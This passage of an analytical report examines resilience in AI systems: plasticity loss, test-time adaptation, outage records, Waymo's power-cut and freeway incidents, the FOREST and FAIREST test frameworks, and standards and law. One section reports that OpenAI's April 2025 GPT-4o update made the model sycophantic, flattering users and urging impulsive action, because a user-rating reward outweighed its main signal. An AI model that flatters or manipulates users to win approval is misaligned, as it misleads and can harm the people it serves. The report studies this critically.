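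Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent vocabulary. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with five billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language, then repeated the sequence. The longest runs had 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

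After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. The main training never included Vietnamese, so the test was the same each time. They also reset the optimiser (the part of the training program that adjusts the weights) before each language, so its accumulated settings could not cause a decline.

The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. Larger ones improved at first, because practice with other languages helped, and then got worse. The model with 83 million weights began to get worse after the seventh cycle. All the models eventually lost plasticity. Larger models took longer to lose it, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for leading models.

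Gradual change seems to do less harm than abrupt change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that, in tests on four benchmarks, networks kept their plasticity (the ability to learn new tasks) longer when one task blended into the next. Developers can imitate gradual change by mixing old and new data or interpolating between them. The result is encouraging for systems whose conditions change slowly, as when a sensor ages, but less so for systems that face sudden change, such as a car driving in snow for the first time.

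But gradual change may only delay the problem. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity when the mix of languages stayed constant, so the loss does not require sudden changes. It was accompanied by several changes inside the models, including growing weights and inactive units, but they found no single cause that developers could remove. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation in which the loss can persist because training can draw a network's weights into a region where they become trapped.

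Systems that keep learning do not always lose much of their ability to learn new tasks. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on a sequence of tasks and found that later tasks became only mildly harder to learn. But the experiment was designed to study changes inside the networks, not to reproduce long-term use.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation tunes a model on the inputs it receives in service, without waiting for labels. One common method adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. Over a long stream of inputs, this can reinforce mistakes. If the model classifies a snowy bus as a truck, the next update makes it more confident that such objects are trucks. Errors can build up until the model assigns almost everything to a few classes, a failure researchers call model collapse.

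An earlier remedy was to restore all the original weights at fixed intervals, for instance every 1,000 steps. This recovers the model but erases whatever useful adaptation it had made. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, propose resetting it only when collapse seems likely. For each batch of inputs, they calculate the concentration of the model's predictions,

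C = Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each class in the model's average prediction for the batch. This is entropy with the sign reversed, so C rises as the predictions crowd into fewer classes. The system resets when C exceeds its own running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and resets more layers the further C is above the average. A penalty during later training then pulls important weights back towards the values they had learned before the reset.

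The correlation between C and the model's accuracy on a difficult test stream had a magnitude of 0.88. The method improved on the best earlier result by 44% on that stream, where one kind of image distortion gradually replaces another. Collapse therefore looks more manageable than it did a few years ago, at least when images change but the mix of classes does not.

A change in class frequencies could cause a false alarm. If a city opens new bus lanes and most vehicles in view really are buses, the predictions should become more concentrated. Without labels, the system cannot distinguish this from a fault that makes the model classify every vehicle as a bus, so it might reset a model that was adapting correctly.

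### What a short run can miss

Stopping a test early can reverse its result. If Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had stopped after five cycles, their model with 83 million weights would have seemed to benefit from endless training. Rimawi's robot with its built-in rule seemed able to recover from both a disruption and the repair that followed, but it became less and less stable as the sequence was repeated.

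Losses can also grow unnoticed. In a second experiment, Gheibi and Weyns simulated ten days of a wireless sensor network with periods of radio interference. The network adjusted its settings about every ten minutes, using a model that predicted how many data packets each option would lose. With interference, an online learner lost a median of 19.6% of packets without the lifelong loop and about 11.5% with it, compared with 8.8% for the best possible choices.

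Retraining on all past data at every decision worked about as well as the loop. But the archive kept growing, and Gheibi and Weyns calculated that after 6,500 decisions, or roughly six weeks, retraining would take longer than the 9.5 minutes available. The test lasted only ten days, so its results alone would not have ruled the method out.

Nearly all of these runs are short compared with a service life of fifteen years. Rimawi's baseline run covered 208 objects, and Moskalenko's adapters received 160 images after each disturbance. Because the gas data cover three years, they are the best evidence here of long-term adaptation, but that case involves one kind of gradual drift and an operator who is always right. None of the experiments followed a deployed system through years of mixed drift, faults and attacks.

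Operators could adapt the Vietnamese test to check whether a model in service is losing its ability to learn. At every release, they would train a copy of the model on the same small task, reserved for this test, and record how long the copy takes to learn it. If learning slows from one release to the next, they could train a new network on the stored data before the old one encounters a change it can no longer learn.

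## What records of deployed systems show

Records of deployed systems are useful, even without controls, because they cover long service and unplanned mixtures of disturbances, which the experiments left out. For each case, it helps to ask what declined, what limited the decline, how long recovery took, what changed afterwards and whether the change lasted.

### Counting outages

The simplest records are the status pages on which software companies list their outages. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's page to calculate two standard measures from reliability engineering. Mean time between failures is the length of the period divided by the number of failures, and mean time to recovery is the average length of a failure. The paper covers incidents over 173 days, from 1 May to 21 October 2024, and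 groups them by the part of the system that failed, such as the software, the computing infrastructure or the model.

ChatGPT's software failed 17 times, or about once every ten days, and the login system failed eight times, or about once every 22 days. Surges in demand caused seven of the ChatGPT failures. The paper lists ChatGPT's failure rate as 9.8 per day, but 17 failures in 173 days is 9.8 per hundred days. The counts are also approximate, because the paper reports 91 failures in total but the components it lists add up to 83.

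The recovery times are of little use because Mishra and colleagues give them in whole days. ChatGPT's mean time to recovery is 0 days, which could mean ten minutes or ten hours. The failure rate started high and then levelled off, as often happens with new machines that still have manufacturing defects. Mishra and colleagues call this comparison "purely suggestive", and ChatGPT was not new, having opened to the public in 2022. The figures are out of date because they cover less than six months of a service that has since changed a great deal.

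Outage counts are a poor measure of absorption because a disturbance that the system absorbs isn't recorded as an outage. Adaptation could appear as fewer or shorter outages from the same cause, but seven surges in demand are too few to establish a trend. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" after repair because developers intend each release to outperform the last. Testing that description would require evidence of answer quality, but companies use status pages to report outages and malfunctions, not wrong answers.

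### Available but wrong

A service that answers on time but incorrectly normally counts as available. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) calls this silent degradation and argues that financial resilience rules, which limit how long a service may be disrupted, were not designed to detect it. Engineers of distributed computer systems call a similar problem grey failure, in which a component only partly works.

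Shelby gives the example of a model that decides on credit applications. The lender gradually takes on customers who differ from those in the training data. The model still scores every application on time, so every measure of availability looks normal, but its decisions get worse. The same can happen if the lender rents its model from another company and that company changes it.

Suppose the model normally gets 90 of every 100 decisions right, but only 75 of every 100 for the new customers. A resilience index based on uptime would be 1, while one based on correct decisions would be 75/90, or about 0.83. Shelby recommends monitoring the inputs and the calibration of the outputs (for instance, whether about 5% of borrowers given a 5% risk of default do default). The lender should also decide in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure.

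This is good advice, but calibration takes a long time to measure. Borrowers may take months or years to default, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. So at first the lender would have to rely on monitoring the inputs, despite the false alarms.

Shelby also writes that AI makes grey failure "the normal case rather than the exception", but the credit example is hypothetical and the paper has no incident counts to support this. The narrower argument, that uptime cannot reveal grey failure, doesn't depend on how often it happens.

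### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

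The disturbance came from OpenAI's own training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

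An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the combined scores are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w, and flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w.

Flattery wins when w is greater than one third. Real training uses many more signals, and OpenAI's account does not give their weights.

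Most of OpenAI's checks gave no warning:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good |
| A/B test (some users get the new version, and their reactions are compared with other users') | The small group who tried it seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
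| A specific test for sycophancy | Did not exist in the release process |

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers despite the experts' unease.

This case is harder than Shelby's because OpenAI was measuring response quality as well as uptime, but its quality measure partly rewarded the fault. A performance curve based on users' ratings could have risen as the behaviour got worse, so the value of monitoring outputs depends on which measures are chosen.

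Little limited the damage at first. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to reverse the update. Rollback worked because drift had not made the old version obsolete.

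OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. OpenAI returned the model to its earlier state, so these changes concern the people and procedures around it.

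The promised changes could count as adaptation if the system includes OpenAI's release process, but a promise made within days of a failure is weak evidence that the process will work better next time. Outsiders would also have difficulty seeing whether the changes worked, because an update that fails the new tests is never released.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent a request for confirmation before it proceeded, and the outage led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to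 congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

This kind of queue can grow quickly. Suppose the people who answer can handle ten requests a minute and normally receive four. If the outage raises this to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour for an answer. Each car may be behaving sensibly, but they all depend on the same limited group of people. This is the saturation that Woods warned about, and testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed it.

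Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, the checks became a bottleneck, although the cars' cameras could not have detected any change in the world around them.

The cars' rule for dark traffic signals absorbed part of the disturbance. The company handled the rest by pausing the service, telling the cars to pull over and park, and returning them to their depots in waves. Its account omits the number of stalled cars and the time service restarted, so nobody can calculate a recovery time from it.

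Waymo then began an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the number of requests, but it means relying more often on the car's software. Waymo announced the update within days of the outage, before it could be tested in another large one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars can also handle an earthquake. That is reasonable, since an earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, and the cars might then be unable to reach a person.

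### Closed freeway lanes, twice in one year

The freeway incidents of 2026 provide a better test of adaptation because similar failures occurred before and after a fix. Waymo reported the first set to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

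After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it informed its cars of planned closures and how they responded. After the May incidents, it restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 cars. The updated software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed a car that might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It therefore aimed both to prevent the error and to limit the harm if it happened anyway.

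In the autumn, Waymo cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), citing the new recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco.

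| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in recall documents | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Who stopped freeway driving | Waymo | California on 11 November, then Waymo in its other markets |
| Remedy | Software update, 16–29 June | None by 30 November |
| Return to freeways | Cars from 25 June, public rides from 29 July, starting in Phoenix | None by 30 November |

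The date for public rides comes from Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in either set of incidents.

Whether the recurrence counts against adaptation depends partly on how similar the incidents were. The June remedy was supposed to improve recognition of freeway construction zones in general, so it should have covered an active closure near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles likewise found that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo could still argue that the June update fixed the faults the company had found and that the autumn incidents had different causes. It attributes the second recall to "unusual circumstances" (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars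 Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

The other uncertainty is how much the cars drove. Incidents fell only slightly, from 13 in 38 days to 11 in 40 days, but the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half if freeway driving had doubled, and risen if freeway driving had fallen enough. The recurrence is therefore good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but weaker evidence that it did nothing. The response was not clearly better in the autumn either. Freeway driving continued for almost six weeks after the first of the 11 incidents, and a regulator, not the company, ordered the halt in California.

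The operator removed the immediate danger by halting freeway trips, but the model itself did not recover. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, however poorly its software recognises one. A plot of incidents per day would show an immediate recovery, while the number of completed freeway trips would drop to zero and stay there. For the service as a whole, the halt is closer to graceful degradation, because the cars kept running on city streets. To restore freeway service, the operator needs a remedy that satisfies the regulator. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

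It is also unclear whether Waymo fixed its cars' handling of stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software that could let a car pass a stopped bus, in use from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed, and Claims Journal notes that most of the violations happened after the fix.

The faulty software was in use for only 77 days, and more than a year passed between the fix and the investigation. If the fix had changed nothing and violations had continued at a constant rate, about 83% of them would have come after it. If it had halved the rate, about 71% still would have. The later violations prove that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but regulators need the violation rates before and after the fix to determine whether it helped.

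### What incident records leave out

Calculating an incident rate requires counting every time a system met the disturbance, including the times when nothing went wrong. In May 2026 Waymo said that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026). At that rate, they would have passed through construction zones about 400,000 times during the 40 days of the autumn incidents, or about 36,000 times per incident. This probably understates the incident rate on freeways, because Waymo's count appears to include city streets as well, and the incidents happened only on freeways.

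A good average can also hide a weakness in one situation, as the overall scores in the snow tests hid the missed buses. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That may well be right, and it matters more for safety than 11 incidents without injuries, but it does not show whether the cars can recognise a closed lane. Waymo's June filing does not compare its cars with human drivers at recognising closed lanes.

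Companies wrote much of the evidence in these cases, and what they disclose can change within weeks. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* notes that Waymo gave no details of the incidents when it suspended freeway driving in May, but the recall filing included dates and numbers. OpenAI's first post on sycophancy said the company had overemphasised short-term feedback, but only the second described the experts' doubts and the decision to release the update anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first post as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem. Such detailed accounts are valuable, but the company still chooses what to include.

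The cases are also a biased sample, since they became known through public failures. They cannot show how often deployed systems fail, or how many disturbances other systems absorbed unnoticed. They also lack a comparison group, such as a similar fleet that met the same closures without the June update. Creating one by leaving known faults in some cars would be irresponsible on public roads. Waymo could instead replay its recordings of the autumn closures in simulation with the software from before and after June. If both versions entered the closed lanes equally often, the update did not help in those situations, regardless of any changes in mileage.

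## Lifecycle test plans, standards and law

Replaying the autumn closures would require recordings, a working copy of the old software and an agreed definition of passing. A company has to arrange these in advance, which is a practical reason to plan for resilience from the start. The US military has funded a detailed method for doing so. Standards bodies and the European Union have written their own definitions and duties.

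### FOREST and the false GPS signal

FOREST, the Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test, grew out of work on weapons that come under cyberattack. SERC, a US network of university researchers, describes the project in *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DTE&A) and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2021). The project aimed to measure "operational resilience", the ability to resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to harmful events during operation.

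Beling, McDermott and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems*, contrast resilience with assurance, the justified confidence that a system works as intended and has no exploitable weaknesses. They describe assurance as a static property of the system as built, and resilience as a dynamic property that designers add as a set of behaviours. In their example, an attacker tampers with a vehicle's GPS. A component called a sentinel compares the outputs of two GPS units and, if they disagree, switches the vehicle to a "resilience mode" that uses inertial navigation, which works out the vehicle's position from its own movements. The comparison only helps if the attack affects the two units differently, since a false signal that reached both could leave them in agreement.

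FOREST divides such a response into eight elements, each of which should yield testable requirements. *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (Beling and Standard, 2022) lists what testers should check for seven of them. These seven closely resemble elements of FAIREST, the later version of FOREST for AI.

| FOREST element | What testers check | Closest element in FAIREST |
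|---|---|---|
| Sensing | How quickly and accurately the system notices trouble | Degradation detection |
| Isolation | Accuracy of automatic diagnosis, and whether further diagnosis is worth the delay | Root-cause attribution |
| Options | Number of resilience modes for each kind of failure | Response |
| Evaluation | Whether the modes are available and operators find them usable | Evaluation |
| Confidence | Self-tests, training, and whether operators choose modes consistently | Operator confidence |
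| Readiness | Whether a mode is ready in the field and the mission can survive in it | Operator readiness |
| Execution | How many modes the tests exercise, and whether the system stays stable in them | Execution assurance |

Beling and colleagues point out that testers can run many ordinary tests by changing a system's surroundings, but resilience tests require changes to its internal state. For a car's detector, testers would have to flip bits in the stored weights as well as show it pictures of snow. Beling and Standard add that a test must account for whether a person has to act. If a car recovers only after a remote operator answers, the wait is part of the recovery time.

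One of FOREST's measures is the number of failures the system detects divided by the number testers inject. A monitor that detects 18 of 20 injected failures scores 0.9. A monitor that sounded its alarm constantly would score 1, so testers also need to count false alarms.

Standard and Beling (2023), in *Measuring Operational Resilience Pilot*, describe measures that are closer to the harm. Test software injects a failure, and testers count the system's hazardous actions and measure the time it spends in a hazardous state, with and without the resilience mode. They can also run many simulations to find out how fast the system must recover.

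A simplified example shows how this produces a requirement. Suppose that a car in snow makes two hazardous manoeuvres an hour at normal speed and 0.2 an hour after slowing down. If it takes t hours to notice the problem and slow down, the expected number in a four-hour snowfall is

2t + 0.2(4 − t) = 0.8 + 1.8t.

Without the slower mode, the car would make 8 hazardous manoeuvres. If the operator will accept no more than 2, the car has to slow down within 40 minutes. No monitor is fast enough to meet a limit of 0.5, because even a car that slows down immediately makes 0.8. An operator who sets that limit would need a safer mode, such as stopping.

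The time limits in FOREST's own material are mostly left blank for each programme's sponsor to fill in. Beling and Standard reproduce sample Pentagon requirements under which a system must report anomalies within some number of seconds or minutes, and regain at least part of its capability between missions or within "[xx] hours". Beling and Standard also caution that such requirements measure components, so evaluators must combine the results with other test data before judging resilience.

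### FAIREST

McDermott, Clifford and colleagues (2022) concentrate on cyberattacks in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part I*, but argue that the method applies to any threat to resilience. Researchers at Virginia Tech adapted it for learning-enabled systems in SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (FAIREST, 2025). They argue that drift, poisoned data and opaque decisions call for different test designs from those for conventional machines. They have begun to classify disturbances, which they call "catalysts", so that testers can choose experiments from a list that includes accidents as well as attacks.

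In SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), project lead Emma Meno defines operational resilience as the ability to "resist, absorb, recover and/or adapt" when adversity threatens critical functions. She distinguishes resilience from robustness because resilience includes how the system changes under evolving or unknown conditions.

The "and/or" makes the definition weaker than the proposal to require all three capacities. The Pentagon's phrase, "recover from or adapt to", has the same weakness, and CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, was still using it in July 2025. Under either wording, a fleet that recovers from every snowfall but never adapts to snow can count as resilient. Test planners can avoid this by writing a separate requirement for each capacity.

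FAIREST has nine elements across three testing phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. The elements are interconnected, so testers need not go through them in a fixed order. SERC's 2026 summary names eight elements, which are the seven in the table above plus retesting. Retesting is especially important for a learning-enabled system, because its response to a catalyst may be a new model that nobody has tested. Root-cause attribution is probably the hardest element to achieve. Moskalenko and colleagues judged drift monitors unreliable when faults or attacks are also present, so a requirement to identify the cause may exceed what current monitors can do.

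The researchers demonstrated FAIREST on a simulated team of agents crossing a minefield in reduced visibility. SERC's summary reports that agents using a FAIREST-based strategy encountered fewer mines than agents using the degraded model, but it doesn't give the number of mines or runs. The comparison is lenient, because almost any sensible response might do better than a degraded model with no help. A stronger test would include a simple fallback, such as slowing down, and would count how many agents got across, since agents can also avoid mines by not moving.

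The demonstration covered one kind of catalyst, which was not an attack. SERC leaves simulated attacks and the choice of threshold values to future research. So far there is evidence that planners can apply FAIREST to a simple case, but little evidence of how much it improves a system.

### A plan for the bus detector

Material on Tradewind, a Pentagon-linked site, also helps with deciding what to include in a test plan. Its checklist for AI projects covers tests of the sensors, datasets, model and environment, both separately and together. Its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists risks including attacks, drift, poisoned data and human error.

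The table below applies these ideas to the detector in a fleet of self-driving cars. It uses the three limits from the earlier example of a testable claim: the fleet always finds at least 50 of every 100 buses in the first snowfall, finds at least 70 within two days, and stays above 60 in the next comparable snowfall.

| Stage | Absorption | Recovery | Adaptation | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
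| Requirements | Set the floor of 50 buses and list the catalysts it covers | Set the level of 70 and the two-day deadline | Set the limit of 60 and define "comparable" | Who chose each number, and why |
| Data collection | Gather enough snowy buses to score them separately | Archive old images and arrange for labellers | Lock away a second set of snow images | Sources, dates, labels, checks for poisoning |
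| Training | Vary the weather and cap extreme values | Save a trusted copy of the weights and build a fallback mode | Practise learning new conditions from few labels | Code, settings, data versions |
| Validation | Test snow, flipped bits and doctored signs, class by class | Inject failures and time detection, diagnosis and return | Retrain on the first snow set and test on the second | Every performance curve, including failed runs |
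| Deployment | Test the detector, monitor and planner together in the car | Rehearse a rollback and a surge in requests for help | Test the update channel and name who approves releases | Software version in each car |
| Operation | Score a labelled sample of buses each day | Time real recoveries and check the crew's workload | Compare each disturbance with the last similar one | Miles driven and disturbances absorbed, as well as failures |
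| Update | Repeat the tests that the change could affect | Check that the old version still loads and still works | Retest clear weather and the ability to learn | Which earlier evidence still applies, and why |
| Retirement | Keep the monitors running until the last car stops | Keep the crew and spare parts until then | Pass the images and incident records to the next system | Where every copy of the weights went |

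The adaptation test uses the second set of snow images because a detector retrained and tested on the same images could score highly just by memorising them. Engineers should also run the old version of the detector on the second set, to check that the second snowfall was not milder than the first.

Several entries under "Recovery" concern people. A rehearsal of a surge in requests has to include the whole fleet, at least in simulation, because one car cannot create a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

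A talk hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association, described testing as a continuum that "does not end until the system retires". The last years may be the riskiest for recovery, because if the fleet shrinks from 5,000 cars to 50, the operator may be tempted to disband the retraining crew while the remaining cars still face new conditions. Retirement itself is easy to overlook, but an attacker who obtains a discarded detector can look for weaknesses that its successor may share.

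### Why an update reopens the evidence

An update can invalidate evidence about parts of the system that nobody changed. For example, a monitor might slow a car when the detector's average confidence falls below 0.65, which happens in snow, where the detector averages 0.60. If a new version averages 0.70 in snow but detects no more buses than the old one, the car no longer slows down, and the earlier tests of the monitor no longer apply.

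The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to draw general conclusions from particular tests. Mishra and colleagues likewise expect each release to introduce potential vulnerabilities and need recalibration.

Repeating every test after every update would be very expensive. A fleet updated monthly would go through 180 updates in fifteen years. The statistical method of Moskalenko and colleagues requires 14,400 performance curves at moderate settings, so applying it to every update would take about 2.6 million curves. The operator therefore has to work out which evidence each change affects. New weights invalidate the snow scores, the checksum, the monitor's thresholds and any proven limit on recovery time. Brake test results can remain valid if the braking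 software is the same and the boxes still reach the planner on time. Records of how long people take to label images should also remain valid.

Evidence about the update process can accumulate even as evidence about each model expires, but only slowly. If 20 updates in a row have preserved the clear-weather score, and each had the same independent chance of failing, the operator can be 95% confident only that this chance is below about 14%.

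Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning once it is on the market, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Developers therefore benefit from specifying the retraining process from the start. But the first assessment is harder, because assessors have to approve a way of learning before anyone has seen the data the system will learn from.

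### When resilience begins

Mishra and colleagues place reliability engineering before deployment and resilience engineering after it. Reliability engineering prevents failures, for instance through data checks, robustness tests and load tests. Resilience engineering deals with the drift, attacks and outages that still occur. The researchers argue that a system made reliable early should need few repairs in the field, although resilience becomes crucial when developers update it.

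FAIREST starts much earlier. SERC wants engineers to consider resilience mechanisms "from system inception" and to evaluate them alongside the model's statistical performance. Researchers behind FOREST take the same view. Sherburne, Clifford and colleagues note in *The “FOREST” Concept and Meta‐Model for Lifecycle Evaluation of Resilience* that engineers can analyse resilience in terms of a system's functions before designing it. In *Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering*, McDermott, Beling and Clifford (2025) would begin "as early as conceptualization".

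Part of this disagreement is about words. Mishra and colleagues classify robustness testing as reliability, but under the three-capacity definition it tests absorption. They also want designers to include fail-safe mechanisms from the start. In their framework, development continues after deployment, so each new version has its own pre-deployment stage.

The division still affects who does the work. If resilience belongs to the team that operates the fleet, that team has to work with what the designers left, and the designers may have deleted the old images or left no memory for a second model. The experimental evidence favours preparing for recovery before deployment. Moskalenko's adapters, which had thousands of training steps before deployment, recovered quickly, and a penalty during training gave the networks with a proven recovery time that property. Operators can improvise some responses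 later, as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt, but its full recovery depended on having kept the previous model.

A new international standard has almost the opposite emphasis to Mishra and colleagues. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), the draft of standard 9837, lists resilience tasks for many stages of an engineering project. Buyers and suppliers agree on acceptance criteria for performance under adversity, planners define an acceptable recovery time and a minimum capability, and engineers choose ways to verify resilience. The list ends with validation and has no entries for operation, maintenance or disposal, although the draft's scope includes operations. ISO/IEC published the final edition, *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026), in June.

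### Which capacities official texts require

The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 9837 defines resilience as the ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity, and lists avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity as its three objectives. Including avoidance is unusual, since many scholarly definitions cover only what happens once a disturbance arrives, and FOREST's researchers treat prevention mainly as part of assurance. Under the draft, achieving "one or more" of the objectives is enough, so a fleet that stayed off the freeways because it could not recognise closed lanes might qualify as resilient.

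The draft also mentions adaptation in a note to the definition, and it treats "evolution", or modifying a system over time, as one way to achieve the three objectives. It is more helpful on the system's boundary, because it points out that resilience often depends on the other systems that maintain and repair the main one. This supports including a retraining pipeline when assessing a car.

ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, defines resilience much more narrowly, as the ability to recover operational condition quickly after an incident. It defines robustness separately, as the ability to maintain performance. Two standards from the same organisations therefore differ on whether a detector whose performance never drops in snow has shown any resilience.

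The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses both meanings of resilience. It lists "secure and resilient" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. It defines resilient systems as those that can withstand unexpected events or changes, or can maintain their functions and degrade gracefully when necessary. A few lines later, it describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function. NIST's other publications add further variants. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (2021) combined several of them into the ability to reduce the magnitude, impact "and/or" duration of disruptions.

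*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a guide for auditors, criticises existing frameworks for scattering resilience among other topics, and cites NIST's combined category as an example. It separates checking that a system "performs correctly" from checking that it "fails safely" because the two need different methods. This separation is sensible because testers could find no way to break into a car's computer and still learn nothing about how the car behaves in snow.

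Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The duties also include detecting and responding to attacks. Article 15 does not require systems to adapt. Its rule for systems that keep learning guards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later training data.

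The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to financial firms, comes closest to requiring all the capacities. Firms must protect their computer systems, detect problems, respond and recover. They must also review major incidents and use what they learn. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service falls under these rules like any other technology.

Shelby's objection that such rules miss silent degradation applies less to DORA than to limits on outage length, because DORA's definition of resilience refers to the quality of financial services as well as their continued provision. A supervisor would therefore have some basis for asking about wrong answers as well as outages.

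| Text | Status | Capacities | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Absorption, graceful degradation or recovery | Evaluate and document resilience; no threshold |
| ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary | Voluntary | Recovery | None |
| ISO/IEC 9837 (2024 draft) | Voluntary | At least one of avoidance, absorption and recovery | Each project sets its own criteria |
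| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems once it applies | Absorption and backup plans; detection and response for attacks | No threshold; providers declare accuracy |
| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms since January 2025 | Absorption, recovery and learning from incidents | Regular tests; firms set their own recovery times |

DORA sets the firmest testing duties. Companies, except the smallest, must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. They must also retest their recovery plans after substantive changes to those systems, a legal form of retesting after an update.

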